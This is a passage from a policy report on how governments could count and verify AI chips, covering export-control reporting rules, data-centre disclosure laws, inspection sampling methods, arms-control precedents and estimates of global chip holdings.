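The exporter files the reports, according to Morrison Foerster, WilmerHale, A&O Shearman and the body of Katten's article, although Katten's opening summary assigns them to the recipients. An American cloud company with a data center in Johor therefore does not have to report merely because it owns the data center, but it would have to if it shipped or transferred the chips itself.

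Each report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product name and stock number, the total processing performance (TPP), the quantity, and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It is due on the first business day of the following month. BIS should therefore learn of a shipment made on December 1, 2026, by January 4, 2027, 34 days later. The draft treaty would allow up to 90 days between updates.

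Unlike the treaty's register, the reports don't include serial numbers or how the chips are connected. A bigger problem is that they record movements rather than holdings. If the cloud company in Johor had 20,000 chips before the rule began and receives 2,000 in December, the report to BIS will show only the 2,000. If the company scraps 500 old chips in January, it doesn't have to report that, and it probably doesn't have to report moving them to another of its own buildings in Malaysia either. Without a starting count, officials could add up several years of reports and still not know the total.

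License applications add data on shipments that don't qualify for the exception. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets several conditions for selling chips of roughly the H200's class to China. Among them, the buyer must screen remote users, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. Checking that limit takes a figure for domestic shipments, which the other parts of the system don't require.

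That figure is unusual because the remote access rule covers only chips exported from the US, so a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it. The federal government doesn't appear to have had its own list of data centers either. When the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, asked for public comments on data centers in 2024, it cited a commercial directory that put their number at about 5,000.

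### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia has become one of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. In November 2026, its trade minister announced that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The planned law would also cover who operates the data centers and where they are. Because it would record the number of chips, the operator and the site together, the law would be closer to a baseline declaration than anything in the American rule.

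Malaysia's plan covers only chips under US export control. A data center could fill a hall with other processors and leave them out of its import figures, although its power use would still show that something was running there. The limit makes sense if Malaysia mainly wants to reassure the US government, but less sense if it wants a census of AI computing, particularly if Chinese-designed chips become more common in the region.

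Malaysia's trade ministry has also said it has no data on the operators' Chinese customers. American suppliers now have to ask about those customers, so they may soon know more about who rents chips in Johor than the Malaysian government does, unless the new law requires operators to give it the same information.

Malaysia already requires a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. Anyone who wants to do so must also notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry announced the rule on July 14, 2025, with immediate effect, though some accounts date it to July 2026. The notices cover only shipments that exporters declare, and officials can't use them to calculate how many chips remain in the country without a record of arrivals, which the planned law would create.

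### What energy reports contain

The European Union has the broadest compulsory reporting, but the purpose of that reporting is to save energy. The Energy Efficiency Directive, as revised in 2023, requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year on their floor area, installed power, energy and water use, waste heat and share of renewable energy, and to give some figures on data traffic, storage and server capacity. National governments can collect the reports, which go into a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024, and the deadline since then has been May 15.

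An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a data center containing only these servers would reach the threshold at roughly 400 chips. This threshold is low enough to cover most sites that matter for large training runs. But the form has no line for AI chips, so the reports for a bank's data center and an AI cluster of the same size can be very similar. The form's measure of server capacity also comes from a test designed for ordinary processors.

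The European Commission's first assessment, published in 2025, covered only about a third of the data centers that should have reported. The Commission can't safely estimate the total by multiplying the result by three, because the operators that didn't report may differ from those that did. For example, smaller companies might not have known about the duty, and companies with large new sites might have preferred not to publicize them. The low response is discouraging for a chip register, because many operators failed to report even floor area and electricity use, which they can take from their leases and bills.

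The United States collects less. No binding energy standards apply specifically to private data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The government offers guidance for its own facilities and a voluntary efficiency label, Energy Star. The federal Energy Information Administration surveys a sample of commercial buildings every few years about their size, equipment and energy use. The sample can be used to estimate a building type's average electricity use but not to locate every building, and the survey doesn't ask for an inventory of AI chips.

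China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes national totals for data center racks and computing capacity, with a separate figure for AI computing. It measures capacity in EFLOPS, or 10^18 operations per second. Every 100 EFLOPS would equal about 101,000 H100-equivalents if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, or half as many if it counts 8-bit ones. These figures are more relevant to AI than the European ones, but the public totals don't list chips by site or owner. A foreign government can compare them with its own estimates but can't trace an error to a particular data center.

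### Objections from operators

Operators tend to object first to revealing their clients. A cloud company's customer list is a commercial secret, and under the remote access rule, information about customers would go to a chip supplier, which may also do business with those firms. The European scheme publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential. This works for energy statistics. It would also work for a chip register that only governments and inspectors can read, but outside researchers would be unable to find mistakes in it.

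The American rule may require less disclosure than operators fear. Its note on customer checks calls for "sufficient information" about the data center's screening and about any ownership or control by persons in restricted countries. A data center might satisfy a supplier by describing its procedures and stating how much TPP it provides to such customers, without naming each one. BIS hasn't said how much detail is enough. Because too little creates a presumption of guilty knowledge, suppliers will probably ask for more than they need.

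Another objection is that operators often lack the information they would have to report. The landlord of a colocation building may know that a tenant draws two megawatts but not which chips are in the racks. The tenant knows its chips, but perhaps only the tenant's customer knows who it is training a model for. If a law puts the whole reporting duty on "the data center", at least one of these parties will have to guess.

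Katten recommends handling this through contracts. Customers would state what they use the chips for, accept a ban on resale to companies in restricted countries, and give the operator the right to audit them and suspend their service. Operators would track the computing power of each customer group across linked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest, which would also make it easier to measure. Contracts cost little and help honest tenants understand the rules. But a tenant that intends to cheat can also sign one, so the value of these contracts depends on whether operators ever use their audit rights.

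The remaining complaint is cost, and Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden for companies throughout the supply chain. A large cloud company can assign a legal department to the 132-page rule, but an operator with 800 H100s and one Chinese customer has to investigate the same ownership questions. Most of the expense in the American rule comes from finding out who is using the chips remotely. Requiring only a chip count would be cheaper, because the smaller operator can get the number, model and serial numbers from its purchase records in an afternoon.

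## How inspectors confirm that declared chips are there

A purchase record shows that a company bought a chip, perhaps years ago, but confirming that the chip is still in its rack requires a visit. Nobody has yet inspected a data center under an AI treaty, so any description of such a visit has to be based on proposals, export-control practice and older arms-control treaties.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors would examine in a data center. They would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, check the chip models and their total speed against any agreed limits, and look for signs of tampering. They would also examine activity logs and records of training runs, but these cover what the chips did and aren't needed to count them.

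### Baseline, routine and challenge inspections

A baseline inspection comes soon after the first declaration and checks the whole list. Routine inspections follow at intervals and can be shorter, because inspectors only need to confirm that the verified count still holds and that the changes the operator reported took place. Wasil and colleagues also describe continuous monitoring, in which inspectors stay at a site permanently. That would be expensive, though it might suit a handful of the largest data centers.

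A challenge inspection starts from a suspicion and can take inspectors to an undeclared building at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request one, but none did in its first 25 years. A request amounts to accusing another government of cheating, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

Seals applied at one visit can save inspectors work at the next. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, puts numbered seals on containers. A damaged or replaced seal is a sign that someone may have opened the container. Inspectors could seal a storeroom of spare chips in the same way. Sealing a hall of running chips would be harder because technicians go in and out to replace failed parts.

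### A visit, step by step

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 H100s in one data center, in 12,500 servers of eight chips each.

The length of notice before a visit matters because chips can be moved quickly. A thousand chips fit in 125 servers, which a crew could probably load onto trucks within a day or two. An operator with a week's warning could remove chips it never declared, or borrow some to cover a shortfall. For short-notice inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, inspectors announced their arrival in the country only 16 hours ahead and named the site after they had landed.

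American export-control officials give more warning. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells the foreign government or company about a check and arranges it through the US embassy, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). At a hearing in February 2026, US lawmakers asked about delays in China. BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, said he had "not yet seen evidence" that anyone was blocking requests for long periods but agreed that a year's delay would not be reasonable, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*.

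On arrival, the inspectors need to tour the site and have a plan of it that shows every hall, storeroom and loading dock. OPCW inspectors also start with a tour, then draw up a detailed plan, inspect the plant and review its records. On a tour of a data center, inspectors may notice a locked room that isn't on the plan, or power cables running to a supposedly empty hall. They can also count the servers by eye, which is much quicker than examining them.

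The inspectors then choose racks at random, on the spot and with their own random numbers. If the operator could predict the choice, it would only have to keep those racks in order. The inspectors should draw some racks from the declaration, to check whether listed chips are missing, and others from the floor plan, to look for chips the operator didn't list.

At each rack, the inspectors compare serial numbers with the declaration, but a number on a label is weak evidence. In 2024, at the Commerce Department's urging, Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro, which build servers with its chips, to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. According to reporting by The Information, summarized in TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, some customers copied the serial numbers of servers they had bought from Super Micro and attached them to other servers. Some smugglers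 also changed the numbers in the operating system. Five people involved in smuggling said they had evaded detection in Super Micro's recent inspections.

Inspectors therefore also have to check that a device is the chip it is supposed to be. Newer chips can sign a message with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, which is much harder to copy than a label. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* reports that Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, uses the company's own certificates to check that a chip runs approved firmware, the low-level software stored on the device. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the authenticity test as a feature of the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The software can also monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes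 the H100. For older chips, inspectors could time a calculation whose answer they already know, because a cheaper processor would take longer.

Signed messages also require inspectors to trust the chipmaker that confirms them. An American export officer may accept Nvidia's confirmation, but a Chinese inspector in Virginia might not, and an American inspector in Guizhou might not accept Huawei's.

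Finally, the inspectors record every mismatch, noting the rack, the listed serial number and what they found instead. Many will have ordinary explanations, such as a server that is away for repair or a clerk who swapped two digits. The form also needs a category for cases the inspectors can't settle. BIS rates each check as favorable, unfavorable or unverified, and uses "unverified" when the officer couldn't get in, find the company or work out what had happened to the goods. A treaty would have to add a deadline for explaining such cases, or they could stay open for years, as many of the questions about Syria's chemical declaration have.

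### How many chips to check

Examining all 100,000 chips would take months, so inspectors would check a sample. The IAEA has the same problem with nuclear material, and its inspectors use a formula to decide how many items to test:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of declared items, and d is the number of missing items that the inspectors want to be able to detect. β is the risk they accept of overlooking a loss of that size, and n is the number of items they have to check.

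If inspectors check a random fraction n/N of the chips, each missing chip has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. The probability that all d missing chips are left out is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

The table applies it to the 100,000-chip data center, with β at 5 percent. The number of servers is lower than the number of chips because some of the chosen chips share a server. The working time assumes ten minutes per server, which is a guess.

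| Chips missing | Chips to check | Servers to open | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 2,660 | 440 |
| 16 | 17,100 | 9,700 | 1,600 |

A team of ten could finish the 300 checks in a day. The same team would need about a month of working days to notice 16 missing chips, because it would have to open more than three-quarters of the servers.

The number of checks needed depends little on the size of the site when the share of missing chips stays the same. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, about 300 checks are enough at a site with 10,000 chips and at one with a million. But a fixed number of chips, such as the draft treaty's limit of 16, is a smaller share of a larger site, so verifying that limit takes more checks as data centers grow.

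It seems reasonable for inspectors to visit every few months and look for a shortfall of about 100 chips, since that many would take about four months to finish a forbidden training run. They probably don't need to be able to detect 16 missing chips at every visit, because a run on 16 chips would take two years.

A cheater could also take 100 chips from each of ten such sites. With 300 checks at each site, inspectors would have only about a 26 percent chance of noticing missing chips at any one site, but a 95 percent chance of noticing them at at least one of the ten. A single agency would have to see all the results and treat even one missing server as a reason to look harder at the other sites.

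The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a fault. If inspectors recognize a fake chip only half the time, they need roughly twice the sample. If they read only the labels and someone has copied the labels well, even checking every chip won't reveal the fakes.

Above all, sampling tests only the declared site. It cannot reveal extra chips that an operator keeps, undeclared, in another building.

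### What the missile inspectors counted

American and Soviet inspectors carried out a baseline count of this kind in 1988. The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It came into force on June 1, after the two governments had exchanged lists of the missiles, launchers and supporting equipment at each site. Between 30 and 90 days later, inspectors visited the declared missile bases and support facilities, including more than a hundred on the Soviet side, and compared what they found with the lists.

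After the baseline period, each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

The treaty also let each side continuously monitor a factory in the other's territory. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recounts that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

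Wasil and colleagues think the short, tightly structured inspections under the START nuclear arms treaties, in which inspectors counted specific hardware, are a suggestive precedent for data centers. START I, which came into force in December 1994, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Inspectors had 120 days to check the declared numbers of missiles, launchers and heavy bombers in baseline inspections. Its successor, New START, combined regular data exchanges with 18 inspections a year on each side.

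The same order of events would work well for chips, with the parties exchanging lists, checking all declared sites within a fixed period, and then making surprise visits. But the scale would be much larger, since one large data center can hold nearly forty times as many chips as there were missiles to destroy under the INF Treaty. A technician can also remove a server in minutes. In *Jensen Huang Said Blackwell Racks Wouldn't Fit In A 'Pocket Or Backpack'*, Gill reports that Nvidia's chief executive has argued that the company's newest systems are easy to keep track of because of their size, with one weighing nearly two tons. But trucks and forklifts routinely move heavier loads, and an owner can take a rack apart.

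Chips also differ from missiles in that most belong to companies, whereas the governments that signed the treaties owned the missiles and kept them at their own military sites. Companies can sell their chips, rent them out or go bankrupt, and the chips are spread over many more places. A government would need a law that lets foreign inspectors into private buildings, including colocation halls where some tenants have nothing to do with AI.

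Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that an AI cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas a nerve agent such as sarin has no civilian use. This range of uses makes it hard to judge a cluster's purpose, but it matters less to an inspector who only has to count the chips. They also expect AI inspectors to revise their methods continuously because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months. These changes affect counting because each new chip generation needs its own authenticity test.

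### American end-use checks

The nearest thing to a chip inspection today is an end-use check by BIS. Officials make some checks before they license an export, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and others after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, and the published figures don't show how many concerned AI chips. RedState's *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread That Could Unravel Much* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked in November 2026 for the results of all checks on AI chips and servers in Asia, including any that BIS had canceled.

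Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made roughly 1,620 of the 1,840 checks (about 88 percent). In the February 2026 hearing, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said BIS had only 11 such officers. If there were about as many in 2025, each averaged nearly 150 visits that year, or about three a week, on top of traveling and writing reports. That leaves no time to spend several days opening servers. Each check also concerns a particular export, so an officer checking 500 chips delivered in March has no reason to count the other 9,500 in the building.

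A June 2026 audit (Commerce Department OIG, 2026) found that officers verify less than 1 percent of items a year after shipment to China and Hong Kong. Even a small sample can reveal missing chips if it is random. By the formula above, if 300 of 100,000 chips were missing, a random 1 percent sample would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

But BIS doesn't choose its checks at random, and the inspector general's May audit suggests that it doesn't target the riskiest shipments very systematically either. The audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. One specialist searched for suspicious transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. None of the specialists made a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and kept no supporting records of their analysis.

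Of the 676 checks in that audit, BIS rated 544 as favorable, 38 as unfavorable and 94, or about one in seven, as unverified. Staff did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavorable result or complete the required steps after an unverified one. The 80 percent favorable rate can't be used to estimate how many buyers obey the rules, because the sample wasn't drawn for that purpose. These checks weren't specifically about AI chips, but the same bureau checks chips using much the same procedure.

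BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. But Peters told Congress in February 2026 that the bureau's resources were "spread thin" (The Hans India, *US vows tougher export control enforcement*). The administration wants to raise the bureau's enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million in fiscal year 2027 and add 370 positions (Mondaq, *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, 2026).

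In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) expects BIS to remain short of resources even with a larger budget, and would reserve visits for high-risk exports. Other exports would get cheaper checks, such as a video walkthrough in which an auditor tells the operator where to point the camera. Video is easier to stage than a visit, and operators could now use AI to fake it. Private auditors accredited by BIS could also make some of the visits, but no accreditation system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid these auditors, relying on them would be risky unless officials repeated some of the auditors' visits.

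### Nvidia's visits and the Megaspeed case

Nvidia also checks on its customers. On November 30, 2026, it said it would continue to visit them after shipment to make sure its products stay where they are allowed to be, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). It will also require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, but it hasn't said when this requirement begins or which chip generations it covers. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed specific enforcement procedures or penalties. Nvidia has good records of what it sold, but it wants to sell more chips to the companies it is checking, so published results would help outsiders judge how thorough it is.

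A visit can leave officials unsure whether chips will stay at a site, as happened with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that acquired nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. In September 2024, a BIS official visited its Malaysian data center, according to a New York Times report retold in the Arabic article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and American officials worried that someone might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence.

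Even if the official had opened every box, the inspection would have confirmed only that the chips were in Malaysia that day. Finding out whether they were still there in October would have required seals, a second visit or some form of remote check.

In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The following month, BIS agents made an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Sales records are worth comparing with a physical count because the difference is the number of chips left to explain. The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a joint statement in November 2026, but news accounts of it don't include that number.

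Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the joint statement announced no criminal charges. Gill reports that the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026. The company denies any wrongdoing. More than two years after the first visit, the public still can't tell whether any of Megaspeed's chips are missing.

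Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a rack with 72 Blackwell chips had turned up at a data center in Shanghai. Megaspeed had used pictures of the project in a presentation to investors, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent chips there, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. The reporters found the rack's serial number in loan documents and traced it through a public warranty database to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Gigabyte declined to name the buyer. It later confirmed that it had originally shipped the hardware to a still unidentified customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. With a register of serial numbers, an official could have looked up who last declared the rack and where.

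### Trade and military secrets

Operators and governments may object that inspectors will learn too much. Even a count of a company's chips by type could help a rival estimate how large a model the company can train. The layout of a hall may reveal details of its cooling or network design. The location of a military site may itself be secret.

Inspectors can count chips without seeing models, data or code, because checking a serial number doesn't require access to any of them. Confidentiality is harder to protect when inspectors also want to verify what the chips have computed, a problem Baker and colleagues address.

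The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets during challenge inspections through managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

Inspectors would come to a data center to see the computers, so covering them would defeat the purpose. Random selection fits much better, since the inspectors would be sampling anyway. Under START I, when inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host could use covers that hid the warheads' design but not their number. A data center operator could similarly cover customers' names and network equipment and leave the serial numbers visible.

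An operator could also encrypt each serial number with a separate key before submitting the list. After the inspectors had drawn their sample, the operator would unlock only those 300 entries and could no longer change the rest. The inspectors would learn how many chips the operator had declared, but not all their serial numbers. But the agency might no longer notice when a landlord and a tenant report the same chip, unless the encryption let it compare entries without reading them.

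Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to confirm that nobody is running an unauthorized training run, but not enough to see what the chips are working on. This compromise looks workable for commercial data centers, at least for counting chips. Objections to access are stronger at military sites, where a government may refuse to admit foreign inspectors at all, but a treaty that exempted those sites would give cheaters an obvious place to hide chips.

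### Who would send the inspectors

Whether companies and governments accept these compromises depends partly on who the inspectors work for. In a proposal published by Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties, the two countries used their own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution in 47.4 percent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate.

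One proposal would create a new agency for a multilateral AI treaty. Its institutional design would resemble that of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), especially in how it works with industry. Its technical design would follow that of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), whose network of 337 facilities monitors for nuclear explosions. The agency would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with measurements that operators provide voluntarily. Its inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when the data looked unusual or a state requested a visit.

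The treaty data cover what states have agreed to in the past, which may not be what worked best. They are also evidence against the proposal if the first agreement is between the United States and China, since two rivals have nearly always preferred to send their own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral inspections would not be enough for a technology that is spreading around the world. A bilateral deal could still come first, with the new agency set up later, when more countries join.

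The most original part of the proposal is an automatic challenge inspection. If the agency's data showed an unexplained jump in computing, inspectors could go without waiting for a state to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states tend not to accuse a suspect backed by a great power. But the trigger would be only as reliable as the data. A cheat could withhold the voluntary measurements. A data center's power use can also rise sharply for innocent reasons, so a sensitive trigger would lead to many unnecessary inspections.

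Staffing may also be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The gap matters most for work that requires judging AI models, and less for checking chips, because a well-trained technician can read serial numbers and run a test program.

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. If a chip agency visited 1,300 data centers once a year and opened 300 servers at each, spending ten minutes per server, the checks would take 65,000 hours. That is a year's work for about 40 inspectors, not counting travel and paperwork. The OPCW has around 100 inspectors.

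## Comparing declarations with chip production and sales

To find out whether a declaration has left any chips out, someone has to compare it with the number that exist, and the best evidence for that comes from the companies that make and sell them. The comparison is a subtraction:

unaccounted-for chips = chips made − chips verified at declared sites − chips in documented transit or storage − chips certified as destroyed

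Nuclear inspectors do the same sum for uranium and plutonium, and call the result "material unaccounted for".

Suppose suppliers have shipped 100,000 H100s to a country. Inspectors verify 92,000 at declared sites, shipping and warehouse papers cover another 3,000, and officials have certified the destruction of 1,000. That leaves 4,000 chips unaccounted for, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days. But if the shipment figure could be wrong by 5 percent in either direction, the possible error is 5,000 chips, which is more than the remainder itself, and the true number unaccounted for could be anything from zero to 9,000.

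| Term | Who has the record | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Chip designers, factories and packaging plants | Outsiders have to estimate it from revenue and prices |
| Verified at declared sites | Inspectors | Samples can miss small shortfalls |
| In transit or storage | Shippers, customs offices, warehouses, server makers | False papers, or chips that move after someone signs the papers |
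| Certified as destroyed | National officials or inspectors | Owners may scrap chips without telling anyone |

The transit and storage term may be large. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March 2026 and was waiting for Beijing to approve the imports. Such chips exist but don't belong in any data center's declaration. Avellar points out that remote location checks offer little help at this stage because they work best after the chips are installed.

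### Where chips can be counted

AI chips are made on wafers, discs of silicon that a factory cuts into small rectangles called dies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, so its wafer records are an obvious starting point for counting them. The number of wafers doesn't convert directly into a number of chips because some dies are faulty. If 10,000 wafers hold 60 dies each, a yield of 70 percent gives 420,000 working dies and a yield of 80 percent gives 480,000.

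Some chips contain more than one die. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI, explains that he was counting dies and that each Blackwell chip has two, so the company had shipped three million chips.

Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the dies. Their sales limit how many AI chips anyone could have made. The limit depends on the chip model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and an H200 has 141, so the memory for a million H100s would be enough for only about 567,000 H200s.

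Packaging plants join the dies to the memory. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), most leading AI chips go through a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS, which has no current alternative at a similar scale or yield. Packaging looks like the best single place to count chips because complete chips first exist there, there are few plants to watch, and an inspector could record serial numbers before anyone has a reason to change them.

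Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much wafer, packaging and memory capacity the main chip designers use. If a designer used enough packaging for a million chips but reported selling 600,000, an inspector could ask about the difference. The remaining chips might be unsold stock, or the sales figure might be wrong.

After packaging, companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Gigabyte build the chips into servers, which then go to cloud companies, distributors and other buyers. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be the server maker. Its sales figures can therefore be accurate without showing who ended up with the chips.

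Customs offices record servers when they cross a border, so two countries' records of the same trade can be compared. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Differences in how the two countries classify or value servers could presumably explain some of it.

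### The balance for the whole world

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory used Epoch AI's figures to examine how much of the world's stock of AI chips has a known owner. Epoch AI traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million total, or 78 percent, to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could probably trace much of this remainder too, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They don't show how they calculated that last figure, so it is best read as an informed guess.

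The figures of 20.2 million chips worldwide and 1.12 million for Chinese companies appear to be in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 percent, close to the 5.5 percent implied by the chip figures.

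Inspectors count physical chips, and that count can differ widely from the number of H100-equivalents. Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. By contrast, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips amount to only 126 H100-equivalents. The total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is therefore not the number of devices an inspector should expect to find. A treaty would need a separate balance for each chip model, with the conversion to H100-equivalents left until the end.

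The total is also for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grows at a similar rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the 20.2 million in the balance will be less than half of it.

Most of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents held by other owners are probably not hidden. The category is what remains after Epoch AI assigns chips to the companies it can estimate separately. It includes smaller cloud providers, national laboratories, companies that buy their own hardware, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller AI cloud providers, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, so CoreWeave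 alone might have room for about 850,000, or a quarter of the category.

### How Epoch AI estimates sales and owners

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they have sold. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by taking the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing products, dividing it among chip models using remarks from its earnings reports, and then dividing each model's revenue by an estimated price. If Nvidia earned $10 billion from H100s in a quarter at an average of $25,000 each, it sold 400,000 of them.

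The price per chip is the weak point in estimating chip sales from revenue. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI puts the revenue at about $126 billion, based on its reading of the company's accounts. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000.

Nvidia's statements can be used to test the finished model. For sales outside China up to October 2025, the model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips, compared with Nvidia's figure of 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, compared with Nvidia's 3 million. These estimates are good for an outsider, but the errors matter more when comparing chips produced with chips declared. A B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s, so the missing 460,000 Blackwells come to about a million H100-equivalents. The 300,000 extra Hoppers offset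 only part of this. The error for Blackwell alone is therefore about as large as the total that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

Epoch AI is also most confident in its estimates for Nvidia. The top of most of its 90 percent confidence intervals is about twice the bottom, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The data leave out some smaller chipmakers and don't subtract chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI thinks retirements have made little difference so far because most of the chips are new.

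Assigning the chips to owners requires further estimates. Nvidia has said several times that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue. These customers are the "hyperscalers", the giant cloud and internet companies Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI divides this revenue among them using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on equipment and buildings. The analysts' estimate of 11 percent for Meta would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a falling share of Meta's spending in 2025, during an AI boom. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised the estimate to about 13 percent.

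Judgments like these are reasonable, but they can be off by a lot for any one company. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000 Nvidia AI chips. That is 116,000 fewer than planned, enough to fill a very large data center, and Meta didn't confirm whether it had met its plan.

Epoch AI uses simpler rules for other owners. It estimates the holdings of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from the capacity of its data centers, and assigns the custom chips that Google and Amazon designed to those companies. It assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to China because there is little sign that Huawei sells many elsewhere.

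### A known owner and an unknown building

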